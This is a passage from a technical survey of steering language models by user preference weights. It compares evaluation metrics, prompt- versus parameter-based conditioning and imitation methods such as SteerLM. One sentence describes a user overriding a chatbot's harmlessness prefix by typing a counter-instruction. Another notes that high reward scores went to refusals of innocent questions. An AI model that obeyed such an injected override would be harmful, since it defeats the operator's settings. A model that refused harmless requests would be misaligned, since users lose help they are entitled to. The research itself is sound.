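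A tau of 1 is much stronger evidence over eleven settings than over five. Five settings can be ordered in 120 ways, and only the correct order and its reverse give a tau of 1 or −1, so the probability of getting either by chance is 2/120, or 0.017. Eleven settings can be ordered in about 40 million ways, which lowers the probability to $5\times10^{-8}$. He and colleagues report a tau of 1.00 both for their conditioned model, MOC, at eleven settings and for specialists at five. The specialists' weights were also further apart (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1), which makes them easier to put in order. Swapping two neighbouring settings would lower tau to 0.80 over five settings but only to 0.96 over eleven.

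Good control in one set-up may not carry over to another. When Karouzos and Aletras reimplemented MOC on Olmo 3 7B, it was among the methods with chance-level reversals. They had changed the base model, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the adapter size, so their result does not refute the original one. It suggests that a perfect tau reflects a particular training run more than the method.

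### Measuring what each user gets

The inner product is the average weighted reward that users get under the preferences they state. It is a good single summary because it combines quality with control, but it doesn't show how much each contributes to the score. In the example, the responsive model has the highest score, 3.5, but an unresponsive model that scored (4, 4) at every setting would get 4. Users would be right to prefer that model, since it dominates the responsive one at every setting.

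Lee and colleagues' minimum scalarised return and preference gap both concern the user whom the model serves worst. In the example, both favour the unresponsive model. Lee and colleagues warn that a small gap may mean the model ignores the preference, and this probably happened with Panacea in their test of harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails prompts. Panacea had the second-smallest gap of five methods (1.245) but the lowest inner product (0.766). MAESTRO had the smallest gap (1.161), but it also had the highest inner product (1.320) and the highest minimum return (0.760, against 0.407 for the next best), so its small gap reflects good service across the range of preferences.

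The worst-case measures also depend on the arbitrary zero point of reward-model scores. For a given preference, adding 1 to every harmlessness score raises every method's inner product by the same amount, so the order of the methods stays the same. But it raises the return more for users who put more weight on harmlessness, which can change which preference is worst served and which method serves it best. As in training, the scores need a common scale before these measures are computed.

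### Why hypervolumes from different papers cannot be compared

Published hypervolumes for harmlessness and helpfulness include 10.59 for MAESTRO, 10.22 for MOC and 0.87 for LambdaMix, but these numbers don't show which model is best.

The choice of reference point alone can determine which model ranks higher. The responsive and unresponsive models tie at 9 when measured from (0, 0), but the responsive model leads 18 to 16 from (−1, −1) and trails 2 to 4 from (1, 1). Extreme settings count for more, relative to balanced ones, when the reference point is farther away.

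Lee and colleagues set the reference point slightly below the lowest score that any compared method gets on each objective, so adding one very bad method to the comparison would raise the hypervolume of all the others. Karouzos and Aletras convert each helpfulness or harmlessness score $s$ to $(s+9)/18$ and use zero as a fixed reference point, which corresponds to −9 on the original scale. The actual scores are far above −9. With the 9-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix's equal-weights setting scores 5.586 and 8.487 and alone covers an area of 0.787, about 90% of the total for all eleven settings. This helps explain how an almost unresponsive version of LambdaMix could still score 0.82.

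Hypervolumes can't always be compared, even within one paper. MOC's hypervolume was 10.22 with the eleven weights used in training, but between 13.3 and 15.6 when He and colleagues tested groups of random weights. They attribute the difference to the random weights missing parts of the front, but that should make the hypervolume smaller. A more likely explanation is that the reference point changed, to (−3, −3) in the second test.

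Several other choices affect the result:

- **The number of settings.** An extra setting can add area but never remove it. Karouzos and Aletras tested conditioned models at eleven settings, specialists at five and one merging method at 25, which puts the specialists at some disadvantage.
- **The reward models and their units.** Lee and colleagues score helpfulness with a model based on GPT-2, while Karouzos and Aletras use a 7-billion-parameter one. Multiplying one reward by ten, along with its reference value, multiplies every hypervolume by ten.
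- **The length limit.** Lee and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens (word fragments), and Karouzos and Aletras allow 1,024 on the same kind of task. A short limit restricts how helpful an answer can be.

Differences between methods also need to exceed the variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO clearly beat Bone Soups, which merges models trained on mixtures of the rewards, scoring 10.59 ± 0.22 against 9.48 ± 0.11. On summaries, MAESTRO ranked first, but its score of 1.478 ± 0.111 was effectively tied with Bone Soups' 1.470 ± 0.026.

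A fair comparison uses the same prompts, reward models, reference point and number of settings for every method. If researchers also published the average scores at each setting, others could recalculate the hypervolume from any reference point.

### Distance from a target and side effects

Users who state target scores need a different test, because the model can overshoot. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, built one for rewriting text. They describe a text by four numbers between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The original text is at $z_0$, the user wants $z^*$, and the model produces $\hat z$. The steering error is the distance $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$, which they split into two parts:

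- Miscalibration is the part of the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- Orthogonality is the part at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of the change the model made. It measures side effects.

Suppose a text scores 0.5 on both difficulty and formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.8 and no other change. The model returns a text that scores 0.7 on both. The steering error is 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, because the text is still too easy. Orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71, because the text also became more formal.

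Chang and colleagues tested ordinary chat models on 64 texts with 32 goals each. They sampled the goals evenly because real chat logs contain many requests for "more formal and longer" but few for "more formal but shorter". They measured all four qualities with fixed formulas to avoid mistaking scoring errors for the model's errors. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen levels. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, which was the best in the Llama comparison but about as bad as in the example above. Rewording the prompt did not help. Picking the best of many attempts helped, as did reinforcement learning on a smaller model, but side effects remained. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

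The steering error does not apply to a model like MAESTRO, because the preference weights it takes do not specify target scores. Developers can still check for side effects at each weight setting by measuring qualities that no objective covers, such as reading difficulty.

### Choosing who scores the answers

All the measures so far depend on the scorer, which is often the same reward model that the developers used in training. He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence, but they use reward models because these are trained on human comparisons. This reasoning gets weaker as training moves the policy away from the kind of answers people compared, as shown by the high scores for refusing innocent questions, such as the one about yogurt.

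Reward models that were not used in training provide an easy check, and in a test by Lee and colleagues, using them considerably changed the assessment of one method. However, two reward models trained on similar comparisons may make the same mistakes.

Verifiable rewards don't use learned scorers. For their maths task, Karouzos and Aletras use a program to check the final number and whether the answer follows instructions such as "at most 40 words" or "no commas". These checks are exact but narrow. When the instruction is to include the word "therefore", an answer passes wherever the word appears. Most of what people mean by helpfulness can't be checked this way.

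Language-model judges can assess more. Gupta and colleagues had a large off-the-shelf model compare answers, and it preferred MO-ODPO to each rival method on both benchmarks. But judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) randomises the order and keeps the answers similar in length. Randomising cancels the bias on average but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. A stricter method is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if it picks the same answer twice. This takes twice as many judgements, but it also shows how often the order changes the verdict.

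Judges can also mistake a good answer for a personalised one. In an experiment in *APM* (2026), a judge that gave one overall score for personalisation favoured generally better answers and those that merely looked personalised. Giving the judge a user profile reduced the problem but did not remove it. *APM* instead scores each of a user's preferences separately. For a conditioned model, this means asking the judge which answer is more harmless and which is more helpful, rather than which better fits "80% harmless". It would also be useful to have the judge score the same answers against a different user's preferences. If the scores barely change, the judge is not measuring how well the answers fit a particular user.

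### Whether judges agree with the users concerned

Some recent studies report high agreement between judges and people. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with a rubric for each user preferred the same answer as human annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. Its kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80.

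Both results probably overstate how well judges would do in practice. The answer pairs in *Personalized RewardBench* were easy to judge, since people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. In the other study, nine computer science graduate students judged answers on behalf of the users in the profiles. They could tell whether an answer matched a description, but not whether the person described would like it.

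The judges did much worse when tested against the reactions of the users themselves. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) collected users' reactions to research reports personalised for them, then had four language-model judges predict which outputs each user had disliked. The judges had information about the user and six worked examples, but they did no better than always guessing the more common reaction. The test was deliberately hard because it matched each disliked output with a liked one in a similar style.

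In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took 550 real conversations from 50 users and had models personalise new answers. Human raters found the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges widely rated it better. The judges also treated 20–40% more facts about the user as relevant than people did. They agreed strongly with one another on relevance, so agreement between several judges is little evidence that they are right. Scores from reward models trained on the human ratings correlated only modestly with those ratings. Human ratings are also noisy, with a kappa of only 0.31 among three annotators deciding which facts about a user the conversations supported. The conversations came from existing logs, so these raters were not the users themselves.

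Judges therefore seem fairly reliable when the criterion is explicit and the answers clearly differ, but unreliable when they have to guess what a particular person wants. This makes them better suited to checking whether answers become more harmless as the weight on harmlessness rises than to judging whether someone who asked for "80% harmless" is happy with the result. A direct test of user satisfaction would let users set the weights, then show them unlabeled answers from that setting and another, and ask which they prefer.

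## Putting the preference into the prompt or into the weights

Developers can give a model the preference vector $w$ in two main ways. They can write it into the text that the model reads, or use it to change the parameters of the network itself. (Parameters are also called weights, as in the title of this section. Below, "weights" means the numbers in $w$.)

### Writing the preference as text

MAESTRO's input starts with the preference percentages ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful.") and a short system message that describes the objectives and tells the model to favour the one with the higher percentage. The user's request comes last.

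Wang and colleagues tested a more mechanical version on summaries. Their prefix names each reward and gives its weight five times. For a user who cares slightly more about Rouge, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, the prefix starts with "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4" and then lists Rouge's weight of 0.6 in the same way. Repeating the weights helped the model respond to them, but more repetitions did not always help more. Karouzos and Aletras put the weights after the request, next to labels such as "pku_harmlessness". MOC uses special tokens, whose meaning the model learns only during training.

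In all these versions, every user gets the same parameters. Attention layers can carry information from the preference tokens to each word of the answer, but the model has to learn during training how to use it. Training on "80% harmless" and "20% harmless" updates the same parameters, so the model's answers will differ between the two settings only if it learns to use the numbers.

When the preference is written in the prompt, other text there can also interfere with it. If a school's chatbot starts each prompt with "Be 100% harmless", a pupil can type "Be 100% helpful" in the request. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a separate control channel that the model learns to use during pretraining and that the text cannot alter. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based steering in comparable models,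 but it is steered by features of the text rather than by weights on objectives.

### Building the preference into the parameters

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps one copy of some of the model's layers for each objective and averages the copies using $w$. If $\theta^{(m)}$ is the copy for objective $m$, the layers that generate the answer are

$$\theta(w,\alpha) = (1-b)\sum_m w_m\,\theta^{(m)} + b\,\theta^{\text{ref}}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha-\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha\,(1-\alpha_{\min})}$$

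Suppose one parameter is 0.5 in the factuality copy and −0.1 in the Rouge copy, and $b=0$. The merged parameter is then 0.38 for a user with $w=(0.8,0.2)$ and 0.02 for a user with $w=(0.2,0.8)$.

The second term lets users choose how close the model stays to the reference model. Here $\alpha$ is the share of the training goal that goes to the KL penalty, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest share used in training. The reference model's share of the mixture rises from zero at $\alpha=\alpha_{\min}$ to one at $\alpha=1$, but far from linearly. With $\alpha_{\min}=0.01$, it is already about half at $\alpha=0.02$. The formula for $b$ is exact for mixing the log-probabilities of ideal policies and only approximate for mixing parameters, but it gave better control than setting $b=\alpha$.

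The copies start out identical and grow apart during training. Each training step draws a $w$, generates an answer with the mixed network and computes one gradient for the mixed layers. It then updates each copy using this gradient multiplied by that copy's weight in $w$. The factuality copy therefore changes most when factuality has most of the weight, and not at all when its weight is zero.

CLP has three versions, which copy all layers, only the attention layers, or only the last layer. With three objectives, copying all layers adds the parameters of two whole models. If the copied attention layers hold 20% of the parameters, copying them adds 40% of one model's parameters.

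Adapters take much less memory. A LoRA adapter leaves a layer's original matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. Panacea, from 2024, writes this addition as a sum of separate directions, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Some singular values are learned and shared by all users, while the others are the user's weights:

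$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} + s\sum_m w_m\, p_m q_m^{\top}$$

The trained parameters are the vectors $u$, $v$, $p$ and $q$, the shared values $\sigma_i$ and the scale $s$. Each objective has only one direction per layer, so the part of the network that responds to the preference is very small.

LambdaMix gives each objective a whole adapter, with matrices $A_m$ and $B_m$ of rank $r$:

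$$W(w) = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}\sum_m w_m\, B_m A_m$$

Karouzos and Aletras use $r=8$ and $a=128$, so the multiplier in front of the sum is 16. They took the design from PaLoRA, an earlier method for supervised learning, and combined it with reinforcement learning that standardises each reward separately. Every $B_m$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the base model for every $w$.

With two objectives, CLP stores an extra 16.8 million parameters for a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. LambdaMix stores about 131,000 extra, and Panacea stores about 82,000 with the eight shared directions that Karouzos and Aletras used.

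### The summarisation experiments of 2024

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on T5, a model family that was already old in 2024, and their main version had 220 million parameters. The models summarised news articles, with two or three of these rewards as objectives: factuality, Rouge and a learned score for summary quality. The objectives conflict because short summaries score higher on factuality, while longer ones score higher on the other two.

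With two rewards, prompting produced summaries that mostly dominated those from Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per reward and averages the models afterwards. But prompting's trade-offs were bunched together, since changing the reward weights moved the scores less than it did with CLP. Copying all layers or only the attention layers gave good, widely spread trade-offs. Copying only the last layer gave trade-offs as bunched as prompting's.

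Summaries of an article about the radio DJ Dave Cash show the difference. With most of the weight on factuality, the full version of CLP wrote "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast." With most of the weight on Rouge, it also named the station and the DJ, but called him Kenny, apparently confusing him with Kenny Everett, another DJ in the article. The prompted model called him Kenny at every setting and wrote the same sentence at both extremes.

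Wang and colleagues tested 13 settings with three rewards. The attention-only version of CLP performed nearly as well as full CLP, with about 20% of its memory overhead. Rewarded Soups did better than full CLP when all the weight was on one reward, as expected from a model trained on that reward alone. Full CLP did better when the weight was split among rewards.

They also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a language-model judge, compare the summaries that 770-million-parameter models wrote of 2,000 articles. The full version beat prompting's win rate by 11.6 points, and the attention-only version beat it by 16.5 points. It is odd that the version using fewer resources did better, and the difference between the two may be noise.

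Two further results suggest that prompting's weakness shrinks with longer training and larger models. The full and attention-only versions responded well to the preference weights after 10,000 training steps, while prompting took 60,000 and still had a narrower range after 90,000. On factuality and summary quality, prompting produced only a single point with 60 million parameters but a much wider spread with 770 million. Even the largest model in these experiments, with 3 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

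### LambdaMix

In November 2026, Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with prompting on newer models. They used the three tasks described earlier: helpful and harmless answers, maths with instructions, and comment rewriting. Their baselines included Panacea, MOC, merged specialists, and HoE, which routes between specialist adapters. The table gives results for helpfulness and harmlessness. The specialists are five models, each trained with a different fixed weighting of the rewards, which were standardised as in LambdaMix.

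| Base model | Measure | LambdaMix | Prompting | Panacea | Specialists | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Hypervolume | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.373 | 0.463 | 0.367 |
| | Helpfulness span | 3.74 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hypervolume | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.633 | 0.739 | 0.620 |
| | Helpfulness span | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hypervolume | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.691 | 0.741 | 0.685 |
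| | Helpfulness span | 1.93 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Hypervolume | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.707 | 0.752 | 0.697 |
| | Helpfulness span | 1.11 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's helpfulness score moved by 1.931 across the settings, compared with 0.300 for prompting. Its harmlessness score moved by 1.982, compared with 0.379. At equal weights, LambdaMix also scored higher than prompting, by 0.21 on helpfulness and 0.32 on harmlessness.

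LambdaMix did not always have the highest hypervolume. On Olmo 3 7B, HoE's was higher on both tasks tested, at 0.784 against 0.763 for helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.558 against 0.529 for maths. On the rewriting task with Qwen3.5-9B, even Panacea's was higher than that of the standard version of LambdaMix (0.395 against 0.386), though LambdaMix did better without standardised rewards.

LambdaMix uses $w$ twice in training, to mix the adapters and to weight the rewards. To see whether LambdaMix needs both, Karouzos and Aletras trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B with equal weights in place of $w$ for one or both uses. They then tested every version at the same eleven mixtures.

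| Version | Adapter mixture in training | Reward weights in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | Varies | Vary | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | Varies | Fixed | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | Fixed | Vary | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Both fixed | Fixed | Fixed | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Fixing either the mixture or the reward weights removed over 90% of the range. The formula for $W(w)$ explains why. If only the mixture varies, the adapters receive updates of different sizes, but every update optimises the same balance of rewards. If only the reward weights vary, both adapters always receive half of each update, so neither specialises in helpfulness. The adapters specialise only when helpfulness-heavy updates go mostly to the helpfulness adapter. The same pattern appeared on maths, where the accuracy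 span fell from 0.287 to 0.050 with only the mixture varying and to 0.017 with only the reward weights varying.

The last row also shows that some of LambdaMix's lead does not come from adapting to preferences. With both uses fixed, the model is in effect a specialist for equal weights, yet its hypervolume was 0.820. The ordinary specialist for equal weights scored 5.040 on helpfulness and 7.747 on harmlessness, which gives a hypervolume of only 0.726. Both models had the same reward weights and generated the same number of responses in training. The main known difference is that the first had two adapters of rank 8 instead of one, though the adapters' starting values may also have differed. The adapter set-up probably accounts for much of LambdaMix's higher quality, but not for its wider range.

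### Why two 2026 papers disagree about prompting

A month earlier, Lee and colleagues had reported that a single prompt-conditioned model could cover the trade-offs well. MAESTRO, built on Llama 2 7B, had a higher hypervolume than Panacea on harmlessness and helpfulness (10.59 against 7.72) and on humour and helpfulness (8.87 against 4.46). It took 8.95 GPU-hours to train, compared with 20.37 for Panacea. On summaries, MAESTRO again had the higher hypervolume, but Panacea had a slightly higher inner product (0.670 against 0.604).

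The two papers agree about Panacea. In the helpfulness and harmlessness tests by Karouzos and Aletras, prompting also beat it on all four models. They disagree about whether a model needs more than a prompt, and neither paper tests the other's method. Lee and colleagues tested adapters trained separately and merged afterwards, but not adapters trained together as in LambdaMix, and Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO. Their prompting baselines were trained quite differently:

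| Setting | MAESTRO | Prompting in Karouzos and Aletras |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 7B | Four newer models, 4B to 27B |
| Objectives in the prompt | Named and described | Named by short labels |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Adapter multiplier | 2 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Responses generated | About 30,000 | 32,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 |

The difference in base models would lead us to expect the opposite result, because newer models follow written instructions better than Llama 2 and so should respond more to a preference in the prompt. Among the four newer models, prompting changed harmlessness most on the largest, with a span of 1.205, which fits what Wang and colleagues found about size. Heavily tuned chat models may be harder to change with a small adapter, but neither paper tests this.

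In Lee and colleagues' tests, the harmlessness and helpfulness scores conflict strongly. Karouzos and Aletras used different reward models and did not report how much their scores conflict. When scores conflict less, training does less to teach a model what the preference numbers in its prompt mean. But LambdaMix produced a wide range of trade-offs with Karouzos and Aletras's reward models, so a lack of room for trade-offs cannot explain prompting's narrow range.

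**Preference sampling.** MAESTRO trains more on the preferences that the current model serves worst. This mattered for humour and helpfulness, where all three fixed sampling schemes that Lee and colleagues tried left gaps. On harmlessness and helpfulness, one fixed scheme covered about the same range as MAESTRO, though with worse trade-offs, so sampling is unlikely to be the main reason there. It may matter more that MAESTRO draws a new preference for each prompt, which gives a single batch different preferences to compare. LambdaMix uses one preference per update, and Wang and colleagues also used one per batch, even for prompting.

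MAESTRO needs descriptions of the objectives that fully cover the extremes, while the other baseline has only short labels. On maths, that baseline was also at a disadvantage because its prompt used the words "MUST follow" for the format instructions, even when their weight was zero.

**Training budget.** The number of responses was similar, but MAESTRO's learning rate was ten times higher and it used each batch four times. Its smaller adapter multiplier offsets some of this. The specialists used the same rank and number of responses per model as the prompting baseline. On Qwen3.5-9B, five separate specialists spanned only 0.450 on helpfulness, and prompting spanned 0.300, two thirds as much. This suggests that the training set-up limited both.

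However, more training is not always enough. Lee and colleagues also reimplemented MO-ODPO, which puts the preference weights in the prompt but trains with DPO. On Llama 2 7B, the trained model gave nearly the same answers for every preference, even after extra passes over the data.

The maths results are stronger evidence against prompting. On Qwen3.6-27B, the specialists' accuracy varied by 0.750 across the settings, but the prompted model's varied by 0.073. A short training budget cannot explain this difference, because each specialist had the same budget. The contradictory prompt might explain it, although the specialists had to overcome the same instruction. The prompted model also had to learn all the trade-offs from the same number of responses that each specialist used to learn one.

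Panacea probably did poorly in the LambdaMix paper because of its settings. Its hypervolume on helpfulness and harmlessness was never more than 0.013 above the untrained model's. With the optimiser that Karouzos and Aletras used, 500 updates at their default learning rate move each parameter by about 0.0005 at most. LambdaMix multiplies this movement in $B_m$ by entries of $A_m$, which are typically about 0.2, while Panacea multiplies the movement of a singular value by two vector entries that are typically about 0.02 each, or 0.0004 together. If Panacea used the default rate, its changes to the network were hundreds of times smaller than LambdaMix's. Lee and colleagues tried learning rates up to 100 times higher, so their test of Panacea is fairer.

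Other studies add only a little evidence on this choice. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with changes to the last layer or the attention layers. Instead of weights on objectives, its models were given a risk level, which sets how much training concentrates on the worst answers. Changing either set of layers worked better than prompting, and changing the attention layers worked only slightly better than changing the last layer. But the comparison used a 70-million-parameter model, which is about the size at which prompting collapsed in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

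*MATO* (2026) reports that putting preference weights in the prompt gave poorly spread trade-offs between helpfulness and humour when the model had not been trained to follow them. Rewards-in-Context also puts numbers in the prompt but trains the model to follow them, and its trade-offs were smooth. Prompts can therefore control trade-offs after suitable training.

Mixing parameters seems to give control with less training, and it is the safer choice when the training budget is small. The evidence does not show that the best control prompting can reach on large models is any worse. The missing test is to train both methods on the same base model, with equal adapter sizes and starting values, MAESTRO's wording and several training lengths. Developers could also combine the two methods. When Wang and colleagues added the reward weights to the prompt of full CLP, control improved slightly on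 one pair of rewards and hardly changed on the other.

### The cost of serving many users

Prompting needs no special software, but it makes the input longer. MAESTRO's preference sentence and system message total fewer than 60 words for two objectives. This addition is negligible next to a long document, but noticeable if most requests are one line.

The position of the preference in the prompt also affects how much computation the server must do, because servers often save the intermediate results for text they have already processed. If the preference weights come first, as in MAESTRO, changing them makes the saved results for all the text after them unusable. If they come after the request, the server can reuse the results for everything before them. With mixed parameters, changing $w$ changes the intermediate results for all the text, so the server has to process the whole conversation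 again.

Mixing parameters takes little extra computation when one preference stays in use for a long time. CLP averages its copies once and then generates text at the speed of an ordinary model. Wang and colleagues found that a method that runs two models and mixes their predictions at every token took about twice as long. LambdaMix can likewise merge its adapters into the base model for a fixed $w$. On Qwen3.5-9B, its two adapters have 13.2 million parameters in total, compared with 6.6 million for the prompting baseline and 33.1 million for five specialists.

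Servers usually process many users' requests together in a batch, and the methods differ most in which users can share one. With prompting, users with different preferences can share a batch because only their text differs. A merged model has a single $w$ built into its weights, so everyone in its batch must have the same preference.

Adapters avoid this problem if the server leaves them unmerged. For an input $h$, a LambdaMix layer computes

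$$W(w)\,h = W_0 h + \frac{a}{r}\sum_m w_m\, B_m (A_m h)$$

The weights only multiply each adapter's output, so each request in a batch can use its own weights. This adds about 0.15% more arithmetic for a 9-billion-parameter model, although the slowdown may be larger because small operations use the hardware inefficiently. Panacea allows the same approach. CLP does too in principle, but the server would have to run every copied layer once per objective. With $m$ objectives, the full version would need about $m$ times the computation. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Karouzos and Aletras report speeds for batches with mixed preferences, so a service with many users would need to measure them before choosing.

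## Training on scored examples and on comparisons

The simplest ways to teach a model what a stated preference means don't require reinforcement learning. Developers can train the model to reproduce existing answers given their scores, or give it pairs of answers and label the one that better fits a stated preference.

### Imitating scored answers

SteerLM, the method of Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, has four steps:

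1. A first model learns to score answers from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. It trains on human ratings of conversations from Open Assistant, a public dataset.
2. The first model scores every training answer, including about 349,000 HH-RLHF conversations that had no such ratings.
3. A second model reads a prompt together with the scores of an existing answer, written as text ("quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9"), and learns to produce that answer.
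4. The second model answers the training prompts with quality set to 9. The first model scores these new answers, and the second model trains on them with the scores they actually received.

Steps 3 and 4 use the usual imitation loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)$, where $r$ holds the scores of the answer $y$. Poor answers are useful training data because their scores mark them as poor. When the model is in use, the user or developer chooses the scores.

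Most of SteerLM's benefit came from the labels. On 80 test prompts judged by GPT-4, a 43-billion-parameter model trained without labels got 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's score. Adding human labels raised this to 96.2%, and the complete method reached 104.2%. Step 4 contributed only 0.5 points. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, but 12 human annotators also preferred SteerLM's answers.

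The evidence that users can control the model is weaker. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 raised the average measured toxicity from 0.063 to 0.104. Measured toxicity increased with each of the four settings tested, but the range was small. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9, but answered "I don't know any jokes" at 6 or below. In the training data, answers to such requests with low humour scores probably failed to tell a joke, and the model learned to do the same when low humour was requested.

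Users can also ask for the bad answers the model has learned to give, so Dong and colleagues suggest letting most users set only some of the attributes.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to trade-offs between objectives. They score each answer with the objectives' reward models, standardise the scores over the dataset, and write them after the prompt to one decimal place. After a first round of training to imitate these examples, the model generates 20,000 new answers. For each answer, they request the maximum score on every objective except one, which gets a random target. They then discard any answer that falls in the bottom 70% on every objective, and train on the rest together with original examples filtered in the same way.

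### Turning weights into target scores

Rewards-in-Context lets users state weights, so it has to convert them into scores to request. If an objective's scores in the training data run from $r_m^{\min}$ to $r_m^{\max}$, the target is

$$R_m = r_m^{\min} + z_m\,(r_m^{\max} - r_m^{\min})$$

where $z_m$ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the weights. The obvious choice is $z_m = w_m$. For equal weights on two objectives, this requests scores halfway between the worst and the best, even if the model could do better on both.

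Yang and colleagues instead assume a shape for the set of reachable scores and choose the point in it with the highest weighted sum. They maximise $\sum_m w_m z_m$ subject to $\lVert z \rVert_p \le 1$. For finite $p$ above 1, the solution is

$$z_m = \frac{w_m^{1/(p-1)}}{\left(\sum_j w_j^{p/(p-1)}\right)^{1/p}}$$

With two objectives and $p=2$, the reachable set is a quarter circle, and $z$ is the weight vector divided by its length. As $p$ goes to infinity, the set becomes a square, and the best point for every user is the maximum on both objectives. The paper uses a rule of thumb to make the targets depend on the weights again. With $N$ objectives, any objective with a weight of at least $1/N$ gets $z_m = 1$, and the others get $z_m = N w_m$.

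| Weights | Linear | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$, with the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.97, 0.24) | (1.00, 0.40) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the paper's tests on Llama 2 7B, the last two mappings gave very similar results, and both beat the linear one. The last mapping was the default. At equal weights, it sets the target for both objectives to the best score in the data, a combination that may not appear in any training answer. A single unusually high score in the data can also change the target for everyone.

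### Why imitation stops improving

If a model imitates its data perfectly, a request for scores $r$ gives

$$\pi(y \mid x, r) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, y)}{p_{\text{data}}(r \mid x)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The model reproduces the training answers that have the requested scores, in the proportions in which they occur. Suppose that out of 100 answers to a prompt, 60 score (5, 5) on helpfulness and harmlessness, 20 score (8, 2) and 20 score (2, 8). A request for (8, 2) works well because the model has trained on answers with those scores. No answer scores (8, 8), and the loss does not reward the model for getting close to that request. In contrast, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ from reinforcement learning raises the probability of every high-scoring answer that the reference model could give, however rare.

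Training on the model's own answers adds new examples, but the model still only imitates them. Yang and colleagues chose their targets for the new answers because HH-RLHF has few answers near the Pareto front, and the extra round improved the trade-offs. When Gupta and colleagues trained Rewards-in-Context further on summaries, it reached a wide range of trade-offs early and then stopped improving. Their own method, MO-ODPO, had a narrow range after one pass over the data but already scored higher, and its range widened with more training.

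Imitation also has no built-in penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a DPO model stayed close to its starting model, but a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted so far that its text had very high perplexity, meaning it was very improbable as ordinary text. The reimplementation differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, so this result may not be typical.

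Tests of Rewards-in-Context have given conflicting results. Yang and colleagues found that it gave better trade-offs than both specialists and merged specialists, on assistant tasks and on summaries. When Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with merged specialists, Rewards-in-Context did better on summaries (a hypervolume of 1.32 against 0.92) but worse on harmlessness and helpfulness (6.60 against 8.79). When scored with reward models that no method had trained on, it did much worse on harmlessness and helpfulness than the methods that used reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to reproduce the scores of particular reward models. That is probably only part of the reason, since the other methods had also trained on those reward models.

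The method's compute advantage has also shrunk. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it took 54 to 153 GPU-hours, depending on the number of extra rounds, compared with 1,477 for five specialists. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a smaller dataset, it took 20 GPU-hours, while MAESTRO took 9.

Several methods keep the simple loss but change what the model imitates. SteerLM 2.0, described in *HelpSteer2* (2024), is meant to fix the original method's failure to enforce the requested scores. It samples several answers from a trained SteerLM model and uses a KL loss to move the model towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule.

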